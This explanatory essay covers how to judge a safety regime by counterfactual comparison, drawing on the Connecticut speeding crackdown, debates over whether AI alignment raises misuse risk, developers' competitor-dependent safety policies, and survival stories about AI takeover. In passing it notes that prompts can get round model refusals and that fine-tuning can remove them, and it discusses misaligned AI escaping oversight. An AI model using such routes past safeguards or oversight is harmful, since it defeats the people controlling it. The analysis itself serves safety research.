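# How to judge what difference a safety regime makes by comparing counterfactual developments

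## What does it mean for a safety regime to make a difference?

A safety regime is a set of rules, institutions or practices that people adopt to reduce the harm a technology does. Examples include maintenance checklists for aircraft and the routine sterilising of surgical instruments. A regime makes a difference if events turn out differently than they would have without it. Only one course of events takes place, so anyone who claims that a rule saved lives is comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody could observe.

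That definition uses a counterfactual notion of cause, which refers to what would have happened if conditions had been different. "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference," the philosopher David Lewis wrote in *Causation* (1973), and he added that the difference must be from what would have happened without the cause. Lewis was offering an alternative to regularity theories, in which one event causes another if events of the second kind regularly follow events of the first. Regularities are of limited help with safety regimes, because some regimes will never have another of their kind. Epidemiologists and econometricians often take a broadly counterfactual approach as well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*.

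### Paths, worlds and baselines

A development path is the course of events over time in one possible world, including what the technology becomes and what harm it does. The path of passenger aviation includes its crashes and the size of its aircraft, and safety measures can affect both. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, allow that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes, whose crashes do more damage. They think the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh that harm. But counting only the accidents that the checklists prevented would leave out any effect they had on aircraft size.

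A possible world is a complete way things could be, past and future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with a woman at her desk, then widens the view to her house, her city, her planet and so on, until it includes everything there is. That all-inclusive situation is the actual world. Things could have gone differently in countless ways, and each of those ways is also a possible world.

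Every possible world is complete, but descriptions of worlds rarely are. "It rains on Saturday" is true both in worlds with a light drizzle at dawn and in worlds with a flooded high street. A world is fully specified (also called highly determinate) when someone has described it in enough detail to settle every question relevant to the comparison. A family planning a picnic can do this quickly, since it only needs to know where the picnic will be, when the rain will fall and how hard. Nobody could write out such a description for a rule that governs a technology over decades. Philosophers use a stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* describes possible worlds as "maximally specific ways the world could have been", which means they settle every question, relevant or not.

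The baseline is whatever one assumes would happen in place of the regime. It is easy to overlook because "without the regime" sounds like a complete description. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In one of its examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and the baseline is a year on the standard programme. The same new programme would presumably look much better compared with a year of no arithmetic at all.

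The expected difference is the probability-weighted average outcome with the regime minus the average without it. For example, suppose a 500-dollar bicycle has a 30% chance of being stolen over the year if its owner leaves it unlocked and a 10% chance if she locks it. Her average loss is 150 dollars without the lock and 50 dollars with it, so the expected difference in loss is −100 dollars, a saving. In any actual year, she loses either the whole bicycle or nothing. A safety regime can also increase expected harm, and Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that, on certain assumptions, AI safety measures do so.

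### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The most natural way to estimate what would have happened without a safety regime is to look at the situation before it began. In 1955, 324 people died in road accidents in Connecticut, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for thirty days on a first offence, sixty on a second and indefinitely on a third. He appointed the local judges, and he threatened not to reappoint those who were lenient with speeders. In 1956, 284 people died, and Ribicoff said that forty lives had been saved.

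Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), identified six kinds of rival explanation for the 1956 drop. Another event may fall in the same year ("history"), such as unusually dry weather or safer new car models, though they thought neither plausible for 1956. Slow processes like better roads and better medical care lower death rates with or without a crackdown ("maturation"). Publicity about the 1955 toll could alone have made drivers more careful ("testing"). Officials may change how they count ("instrumentation"). When Prussia moved its record keeping from the local police to the national civil service in the 1880s, its suicide figures rose 20% in a year, but Campbell and Ross found no such change in record keeping in Connecticut. Accident totals also rise and fall for no identifiable reason ("instability"), and the 1956 drop was less than half the size of the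 previous year's rise.

Their sixth rival explanation, regression to the mean, is the most serious. A governor is most likely to crack down after an exceptionally bad year, and the following year is usually less bad whatever he does. The toll of 1955 plausibly caused the crackdown, which makes it a poor guide to what 1956 would have been like without one. The same problem arises for any safety regime that people adopt in response to a disaster.

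Officials changed the comparison partway through. By the beginning of September 1956, Connecticut had recorded 194 deaths, against 195 at the same point in 1955, so the apparent saving had shrunk to one life. Officials then pointed to the national trend, which was up 7%. The same rise in Connecticut would have meant about 209 deaths, so by that standard the state had saved about fifteen lives. The estimate grew only because officials had changed their assumption about what would have happened otherwise.

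Campbell and Ross also compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Death rates fell in all four in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's, which weakens the governor's case for the crackdown. Over the next three years, however, Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept falling, and regression to the mean does not easily explain a gap that keeps widening. The strongest statistical test they report gave a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07, close to the conventional threshold for significance. Even with nine years of data and four comparison states, they concluded only that deaths had shown a sustained downward trend, without unequivocal proof that the crackdown was the reason.

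### The missing outcome

Statisticians have a compact notation for what Ribicoff lacked. Let Y be the outcome of interest, here road deaths in a year. Y(1) is the outcome with the regime. Y(0) is the outcome that the same place would have had in the same year without it. The effect of the regime is then

Y(1) − Y(0).

These are called potential outcomes. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces the framework to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. For Connecticut in 1956, Y(1) is 284 and Y(0) is unknown. Ribicoff used 324 for Y(0), which gave an effect of −40. The effect was −6 if the toll would have fallen back to 290 anyway, and −56 if it would have risen to 340. All three answers fit the recorded deaths equally well.

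Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, meaning the person, place or thing on which the cause acts. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes it as a missing-data problem, since every unit lacks at least one of its two outcomes.

Holland still thought causal knowledge was possible. People who flick a light switch seldom doubt that the flick turned on the light, but their confidence depends on two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response to a condition does not depend on when it is applied, so a room left alone would be as dark now as it was a moment ago. Causal transience means that the earlier condition does not affect the later response, so the moment of darkness does not change how the lamp responds to the switch. A before-and-after comparison applies the same reasoning to a whole society. Holland remarks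 that he might doubt what his flick had done if the light had been going on and off by itself, and Connecticut's death toll had likewise been going up and down by itself for years. Both assumptions are even harder to defend for a technology under rapid development, because machines in the fifth year differ from those in the first, and what developers learned before there were rules shapes how they respond to the rules.

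Researchers can also get around the problem by using information from other units. They may assume that two units are similar enough for one to stand in for the other, as if Rhode Island were Connecticut without the crackdown. Or they may estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. This is written E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average. Random assignment makes that estimate trustworthy because it makes which units get the treatment independent of how each would have fared. Connecticut's crackdown was not random, because a bad year prompted it. Holland also points out that when effects vary widely between units, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. This limitation remains however much data researchers collect.

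One unit's treatment can also affect another unit's outcome. Campbell and Ross suspected that the crackdown slowed traffic across the state line, in which case comparing Connecticut with its neighbours understates the effect. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that if each unit's outcome may depend on every unit's treatment, each of N units has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two, which is 32 each for Connecticut and its four neighbours.

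A regime that covers the whole world is a single treatment applied to a single unit, so there are no other units to compare it with. An average effect can still exist, but it has to be taken over possible worlds weighted by their probabilities. In Holland's model a probability is a proportion of units in a population, but for a worldwide regime it has to be something else, such as a degree of belief or the share of simulation runs that end badly.

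The comparison draws on several fields. Researchers in causal inference identify the assumptions under which data can be used to estimate the unobserved outcome. Philosophers clarify what "would have happened without it" means and which possible worlds are relevant. Forecasters assign probabilities to outcomes before anyone can observe them.

Simulation is one attempt to forecast a policy's effects with statistical rigor. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) proposes evaluating policies in simulated online communities by running a discussion thread many times from the same starting state, with and without the intervention, and estimating the probability of the outcome in each condition. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) argues for learning about the impacts of AI policy options before more expensive evaluations such as randomized trials. Simulation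 allows researchers to restart the same thread, which is impossible with a real society, but the method depends on the assumption that simulated people behave enough like real ones.

### An invented example

Suppose a rule forbids developers to train large AI models without a licence. In this fictitious example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the rule and 15% with it. Let Y be 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if none does. Then E[Y(1)] is 0.15, E[Y(0)] is 0.20, and the expected difference is −0.05. The rule lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, a quarter of the original risk.

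Experience would do little to confirm that the rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If the rule came into force and no catastrophe followed, that would be weak evidence that it had worked, because the chance of no catastrophe was 80% without it. A catastrophe would not refute the rule's supporters either, since they had put the risk at 15% with the rule in force.

A regime can also make a difference while leaving most of the problem unsolved. In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal judge whether an international environmental agreement matters by comparing actual performance with a no-regime counterfactual. To judge whether it solves the problem, they compare actual performance with the best achievable result, which they call the collective optimum. One formula they discuss, from Helm and Sprinz, divides the improvement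 a regime achieved by the improvement that was possible. If zero risk counts as the optimum, the licensing rule scores 5/20, or 0.25. The political scientist Oran Young objected that their way of constructing the no-regime case tends to exaggerate what regimes contribute, and that people will always dispute what counts as optimal.

There are two further difficulties with the figure of 5 percentage points. One is that "the licensing rule" could describe many different worlds. On the standard analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is a function from worlds to truth values, and "the licensing rule is in force" is true in worlds where the inspectors are competent, in worlds where they approve every application, and in worlds where the developers move abroad. Connecticut's crackdown was just as loosely defined. The courts found a larger share of accused speeders not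 guilty, some drivers went on driving with suspended licences, and in July 1956 the police added radar and unmarked cars, which one might count as part of the same regime or as a second one. So the 15% is already an average over versions of the rule that carry different risks, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each version.

The other difficulty is that someone must choose which worlds to compare. A world with the licensing rule looks very good compared with a world without it in which developers race recklessly, but it may look no better than one in which the same developers are cautious of their own accord. The natural remedy is to choose the most similar world without the rule, but someone must still decide which similarities matter.

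## What should a world with the regime be compared with?

An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. People who work on AI safety mostly assume that better alignment methods make the world safer. One philosopher has argued the opposite, and another replied that the first had compared the wrong things. Alignment methods are practices meant to reduce harm, so they count as a safety regime, and the exchange shows how much our judgment of a regime's effect depends on the baseline we compare it with.

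### The case against easy alignment

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, was responding to a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini to build AI systems as "language agents". A language agent has a large language model that does most of its information processing, plus text files that hold its beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. Developers can give it a goal in plain English, such as organising a Valentine's Day party, and can read its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this makes people less likely to lose control of powerful AI. Inchul Yum accepted that and argued from it as follows:

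1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to lead to harm.
3. If so, they make harmful AI systems more likely, and the strategy probably does humanity more harm than good.

It follows that language agents probably do more harm than good. The third premise combines a claim about risk with a claim about the overall balance. For the claim about risk, Yum points to armies, repressive governments and criminals, who all have strong incentives to build harmful systems if they can. He admits that the claim about the balance is more speculative, and he supports it with a table of what "powerfully aligned AI" might bring:

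| Type of capability | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Better cancer detection | Advanced bioweapons |
| Educational | Good teaching for more people in developing countries | Deepfakes and mass misinformation |
| Assistive | Navigation for people with visual impairments; personal assistants | Attacks that make AI systems malfunction |
| Social and emotional | Companions for people with mental health problems | Ubiquitous surveillance |
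| Law enforcement and security | Predictive policing | Scams and cyberattacks |
| Economic | Higher productivity | Job losses and inequality; market manipulation |

Yum gives three reasons why the bad outcomes may outweigh the good ones. First, some harms are irreversible. A bioweapon could cause human extinction in a single event, while none of the benefits guarantees survival. Second, malicious users face fewer obstacles, since a cancer detector has to pass tests and win approval before hospitals use it, but a criminal's software does not. Third, causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. He adds that the table is only a sample and that other technologies could lead to the same outcomes.

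### Counting only what changes

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that malicious use is a serious risk and that reducing one risk may increase the other, but he objects to the way Yum adds up the outcomes. He says an alignment strategy is likely to improve safety if a safe outcome is more probable given the strategy than on some baseline. The probability of a safe outcome given that people adopt a strategy may not measure the strategy's effect, but that difference doesn't affect this dispute. For simplicity, he uses as his baseline AI research continuing at its normal rate without any alignment strategy.

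Many of Yum's entries make little difference against that baseline. Surveillance and cancer detection depend on advances in computer vision and language models that are expected whether or not anyone solves alignment. Kirk-Giannini therefore weighs each outcome only by how much the strategy changes its probability and value. He also points out that Yum's table leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, although preventing one is the main reason for building language agents.

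Some invented figures show what these two changes do to the result:

| Outcome | Without the strategy | With the strategy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous AI surveillance | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Much better cancer detection | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Catastrophe through malicious use | 2% | 4% | +2 points |
| Catastrophe through misalignment | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

Surveillance is very likely and very bad, but it does not count against the strategy because it is just as likely without the strategy. If we left out misalignment, the strategy would add 2 points of catastrophic risk. With misalignment included, it removes 3 points on balance, assuming that the two catastrophes are equally bad and never happen together. But if the strategy reduced the risk from misalignment only from 2% to 1%, it would add 1 point on balance, and Yum would be right. So he needs an argument that alignment increases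 expected harm from misuse by more than it reduces expected harm from misalignment.

Yum remarks that the failures of misaligned systems are often harmless. One of his examples is a virtual assistant that gives unhelpful answers about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about advanced systems that competently do something nobody intended, not simple systems that produce nonsense. This seems right, since the mistakes of weak systems are poor evidence of what powerful ones would do.

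Kirk-Giannini does not dispute Yum's claim that easier alignment increases the risk of misuse. He does not show that alignment is safe on balance, only that Yum has not shown it to be unsafe. Part of Yum's paper already makes the kind of argument Kirk-Giannini asks for, about what language agents would add. In answer to the objection that malicious people can already do plenty of harm, Yum says that language agents would help people who can't program well enough to build AI systems on their own. They might also embolden a group that is hesitating to use AI to build a bioweapon for fear of errors, because the group could read the system's plans. Yum does not estimate how much language agents would add in these cases.

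Kirk-Giannini's baseline has a weakness too. Yum notes that better-aligned systems tend to be more useful. If so, developers without any alignment method would have less useful products to sell, and research might be slower than normal. Slower research could also mean less risk from misalignment, in which case the 10% in the invented table would be too high. A baseline has to include everything that would change without the strategy.

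### Which alignment techniques increase misuse?

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) continue the debate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. AGI seems to pose a dilemma, because a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one might let its operators do so. They conclude that the two risks do trade off, but that how much they do depends on the context and needs empirical research.

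Their reason is that the concept of alignment does not by itself imply more misuse. An AGI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would ignore none of those interests. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system could be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to carry out a dictator's long-term plans. Conversely, partial alignment might do little to prevent a takeover but still make a single catastrophic misuse feasible.

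In practice, they think several influential techniques plausibly do increase the risk of misuse. Some of these techniques train models on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. In constitutional AI, another language model provides the feedback. Both techniques make models more helpful and honest, including to someone who wants to make a poison. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users regularly find prompts that get round the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. In representation engineering, developers change a model's internal activity directly to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power, but the same method can make it less honest. Whoever controls the model can use either approach to give it malicious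 goals.

How much a technique adds to the risk depends on who can use it. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with prompts, but training it on new feedback requires permission to fine-tune it, and representation engineering requires access to its internals. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone do all three. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see robustness research as a likely exception. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, so it might block misuse through prompts without making the model easier to redirect. They examined only a few techniques and call the matter "necessarily speculative".

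They argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible, without any prior alignment. That is a strong reason to expect alignment to have a large effect on the risk of misuse when the baseline is no alignment at all. But a company considering one more alignment technique already has models that follow instructions fairly well, and those models are its baseline. The extra technique might add much less to the risk than all the earlier ones did together.

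### Four baselines

In the invented example, a licensing rule for large AI models cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The 20% has so far stood for the risk "without the rule", which could mean at least four things. Suppose that it is the risk if present practice continues, and add three more invented figures:

| Baseline | What happens instead of licensing | Risk | Change with licensing (15%) |
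|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | Developers also drop their voluntary safeguards | 25% | −10 points |
| Present practice continued | Voluntary safeguards develop as they would have anyway | 20% | −5 points |
| Next most likely regime | The legislature requires independent tests of new models | 12% | +3 points |
| Best attainable regime | Licences, independent tests and international enforcement | 8% | +7 points |

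The licensing rule is the same in all four rows. A supporter who compares it with no regime can say it removes 10 points of risk, and an opponent who compares it with mandatory testing can say it adds 3. They may agree about every probability in the table and disagree only about the baseline.

Each baseline suits a different purpose. Comparing with no regime measures the total effect of safety practices, but it counts the effects of existing voluntary safeguards as effects of the new rule. Kirk-Giannini uses a similar baseline but keeps the normal pace of research. Comparing with continued present practice isolates what the rule adds. If companies were about to strengthen their safeguards anyway, this baseline has to include the improvement, just as a baseline for Connecticut's crackdown on speeding has to include the improvements in roads and medical care that were happening regardless.

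A legislator voting on a safety rule needs to know what would happen if it didn't pass. Often another bill is under consideration. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes two US bills that OpenAI reportedly supports. The FRONTIER Act would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators. The other bill, which senators are still drafting, would let the Secretary of Commerce subject new models to safety tests before release. Anyone who compares either bill with having no federal law may be overlooking the possibility that the other would pass instead.

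Usually nobody knows which alternative would follow, so the legislator has to average over them. Suppose that if licensing does not pass, there is a 50% chance of the testing law, with a risk of 12%, and a 50% chance that present practice continues, with a risk of 20%. The average risk is 16%. Licensing then reduces the risk by only 1 percentage point, to 15%, which might not justify its cost.

The best attainable regime is a useful standard for criticism because it shows how much room for improvement remains. If the lowest achievable risk is 8%, licensing achieves 5 of the 12 percentage points of possible risk reduction, or about 0.42 on the Helm and Sprinz formula, compared with 0.25 if the optimum is zero risk. The 7-point gap between licensing and the best regime is not harm that licensing causes, so it is a reason to vote against licensing only if rejecting it would make the better regime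 sufficiently more likely.

### When one developer stops and others continue

The baseline covers only what would happen without the regime, so the comparison must also account for how other people respond to the regime. One possible response is displacement, in which others take over a harmful activity that someone gives up. According to InfoCom, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because a slowdown would let China get ahead. If he is right, an American slowdown would reduce risk by less than its effect on American companies alone would suggest.

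The extreme case has two developers, A and B, either of whom would cause the harm alone:

| | B continues | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | Harm | Harm |
| **A stops** | Harm | No harm |

Let Y be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. If A stops while B continues, Y stays at 1, so A's decision has an effect of 0. The same is true of B's decision if A continues. If both stop, Y changes from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Someone who compared A's restraint and B's restraint separately with present practice would therefore conclude that both were useless, even though together they would prevent the harm.

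If developers A and B both continue and the harm happens, neither made a difference, because the other would have brought it about anyway. Yet together they caused it, which is a problem for the idea that a cause is something that makes a difference. A's stopping would change nothing as long as B continues, but if B stops, A's decision determines whether the harm happens.

Real risks are rarely so certain. Suppose A and B each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If A stops and B continues as before, the chance falls to 10%, so A's restraint removes 9 percentage points. In general, if each developer has a probability p of causing the harm, one developer's restraint removes p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 1. At a lower p, unilateral restraint is useless only if there is displacement,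 meaning that B's risk rises because A stopped. If B hires A's researchers, wins its customers and works faster, B's own risk might rise from 10% to 19%, and A would have achieved nothing. If B's risk rose to 25%, A would have increased the total risk by stopping.

One party's restraint can also lead another to stop. In the earlier case, where the harm is certain unless both stop, suppose that B would definitely continue if A did, but has a 30% chance of stopping if A stops. A's restraint then lowers the risk from 100% to 70%, entirely because it may lead B to stop.

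Joint restraint avoids the problem, but it is harder to arrange. InfoCom reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been working on a common safety framework. Lawyers have warned that coordination between the big laboratories might count as restricting output under American competition law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government consider an exemption, while OpenAI's head of policy thought none was necessary. Aidan Gomez, who runs their rival Cohere, objected that the leading laboratories could use safety rules to preserve their lead.

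OpenAI has proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not suffer commercially, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A law that binds every developer could also protect careful companies in this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect measures that weaken competitive races to reduce both misuse and AI takeover, but they do not expect this of most alignment techniques.

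### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Two leading developers now account for displacement in their safety policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world more dangerous if others continued without strong safeguards, because the least careful companies would then set the pace of the field and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

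The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4 of July 2026, deals with three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
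- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a pause when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic is worried about. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

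Anthropic also allows itself to justify going ahead by "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If it uses this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is enough.

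OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a similar clause. When OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. If it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 announcement.

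Critics have attacked both companies' policies. PC Gamer described Anthropic's change as abandoning its defining safety promise, and quoted its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among others. Some critics doubt that OpenAI had promised much in the first place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim stated in its title.

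The two-developer case reveals a problem with marginal risk analysis that better enforcement would not solve. If A and B would each cause the harm alone, each can correctly report that it adds nothing to the risk from the other. Both continue, and the harm happens. B imposes its risk "unavoidably" only if nothing A does could influence B. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase has the same weakness, since in this case A could drop all its safeguards without increasing the risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor prevents a race all the way to the bottom, but it still allows a careful company to weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly better than a careless one's.

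Promises that depend on competitors have an advantage too. If A promises to stop whatever happens, B can continue and have the market to itself. If A promises to stop only if B does, B gains less by continuing. But A then gives up what it could have achieved by stopping alone, which was a 9-point reduction in risk when each developer had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. And if both developers make the conditional promise, they can keep it either by both stopping or by both continuing while each waits for the other. To move from continuing to stopping, each needs good evidence of what the other is doing, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

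## What if a policy or a philosophical position covers many possible worlds?

A pause on AI development could last six months or thirty years. It could bind one company or every country, and it could stop the training of new models or only their release. "There is a pause" is true in all of these possible worlds, although AI may do far more harm in some than in others. "The government regulates AI" and predictions such as "alignment will succeed" also cover many possible worlds. A policy or position that could come true in many different ways is a coarse option, and each specific way is a version. A coarse option has no single outcome to compare with the baseline, so anyone comparing it has to pick a version or average over several.

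### Four ways to survive AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the futures in which humanity survives AI into four groups. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and they describe two ways in which each could fail:

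| Survival story | What happens | Some versions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Larger language models never learn to plan; developers run out of human data |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | A ban on anything beyond current systems, on all machine learning, or even on programming languages |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity | AI that cares only about mathematics; AI that leaves Earth; AI that rules the world but lets people flourish |
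| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that aims to destroy humanity | Lie detectors for AI models; a dependable shutdown button |

One story can play out in very different ways. Governments might ban powerful AI after a long public debate, because their leaders want to protect their own power, because AI systems persuade them to, or after an accident. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne remark that if an AI system wiped out half of humanity, the survivors would surely agree to a permanent ban. So "humanity bans dangerous AI" could describe a world with a peaceful treaty or one where about four billion people have died.

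Whether it matters that a survival story covers many possible worlds depends on the outcome we measure. Let Y be 1 if AI destroys humanity and 0 if it does not. Then Y is 0 in every version of every survival story, so the stories are precise enough for estimating the chance that humanity survives, which is one way their authors use them. If Y is the number of deaths, or how much freedom people have, the stories are far too coarse.

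Survival stories are also successful by definition. The ban in a cultural plateau has to protect humanity for thousands of years, but a ban proposed in parliament might collapse after ten years. If we compared a cultural plateau with continued AI development, the ban would be safer only because we had assumed that it works. To evaluate the proposal, we would have to include worlds where countries adopt a ban and it fails.

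### A story for everything else

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat the four stories (technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight) as layers of protection. They estimate the risk that AI destroys humanity by multiplying together the probability that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. With invented probabilities of 90%, 90%, 60% and 50%, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 24%.

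This works only if the stories cover every way of surviving. In his commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a world that fits none of them well. In this world, many AI systems are far more capable than people, many or all of them are misaligned, and some are entirely outside human control. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over might meet resistance from the others. Dung suggests that a similar reason may explain why people haven't destroyed humanity: no individual can, and large groups who wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

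Adding a fifth story for every way of surviving not covered by the first four would make the list logically exhaustive. But Dung objects that nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without knowing roughly what it contains. In the invented example, a 10% chance of "something else" would lower the risk from 24% to 22%, and a 40% chance would lower it to 15%, and we would have no reason to prefer either figure. Widening the definition of oversight doesn't help either if the person estimating its probability never thinks of the extra worlds. A catch-all category can still serve as a reminder that a list may be incomplete. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the harms AI could do to society, uses its first category as a hedge against gaps in the other five.

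Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because people may overlook some of the ways humanity could survive. Arguments that describe how AI would destroy humanity give a lower bound, because they may leave out other ways it could happen. He recommends using both methods. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

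In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point in principle and are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. They call their taxonomy "conceptual engineering", a useful way of dividing up the future that others may refine. But they doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. Suppose you wonder whether a friend will come to your party, and you list the obvious reasons he might not: illness, a better party, a cancelled babysitter. Your estimate ignores unknown reasons, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason not on the list.

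The analogy seems too favourable to them. People know why guests stay away because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI. The new story also leaves out important details. If the AI systems in it bargain with each other, the aligned ones might secure a share of the world's resources that humanity could live on. If they fight, or if a few misaligned systems can easily kill everyone, humanity may not survive. For such reasons, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne find it hard to say whether many superhuman systems would be safer than one.

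### Three versions of the licence

Suppose that the 15% risk of catastrophe under the licensing rule is a supporter's average over three versions of it, and that a sceptic gives the same versions different weights:

| Version | Risk | Supporter's weight | Sceptic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors enforce the rule strictly | 8% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Inspectors enforce it weakly | 18% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
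| The rule drives development abroad | 28% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Average risk** | | **15%** | **20%** |

The supporter calculates 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 28 = 15. The sceptic calculates 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 18 + 0.4 × 28 = 20, which equals the risk without the rule, so by this estimate the rule has no overall effect. They agree about how dangerous each version is but disagree about how well the state inspects companies and how readily companies leave. A specialist in public administration might know more about those two questions than a specialist in AI.

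They don't need exact weights to settle it. If s is the weight of strict enforcement and a is the weight of development moving abroad, weak enforcement has the remaining weight, 1 − s − a, and the average risk in per cent is

8s + 18(1 − s − a) + 28a = 18 + 10(a − s).

The rule therefore lowers the risk if a is less than s + 0.2. A supporter can establish this by showing that strict enforcement is at least as likely as an exodus, because the average would then be at most 18%, whatever the chance of weak enforcement.

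The baseline has versions too. Suppose that without the rule there is a 25% chance that developers are careful of their own accord (10% risk), a 50% chance that they carry on much as now (20% risk) and a 25% chance that they race recklessly (30% risk). The average is still 20%, but people who choose their versions can get very different results:

| Comparison | With licensing | Without licensing | Difference |
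|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's average with the average baseline | 15% | 20% | −5 points |
| Strict enforcement with a reckless race | 8% | 30% | −22 points |
| Development abroad with careful developers | 28% | 10% | +18 points |

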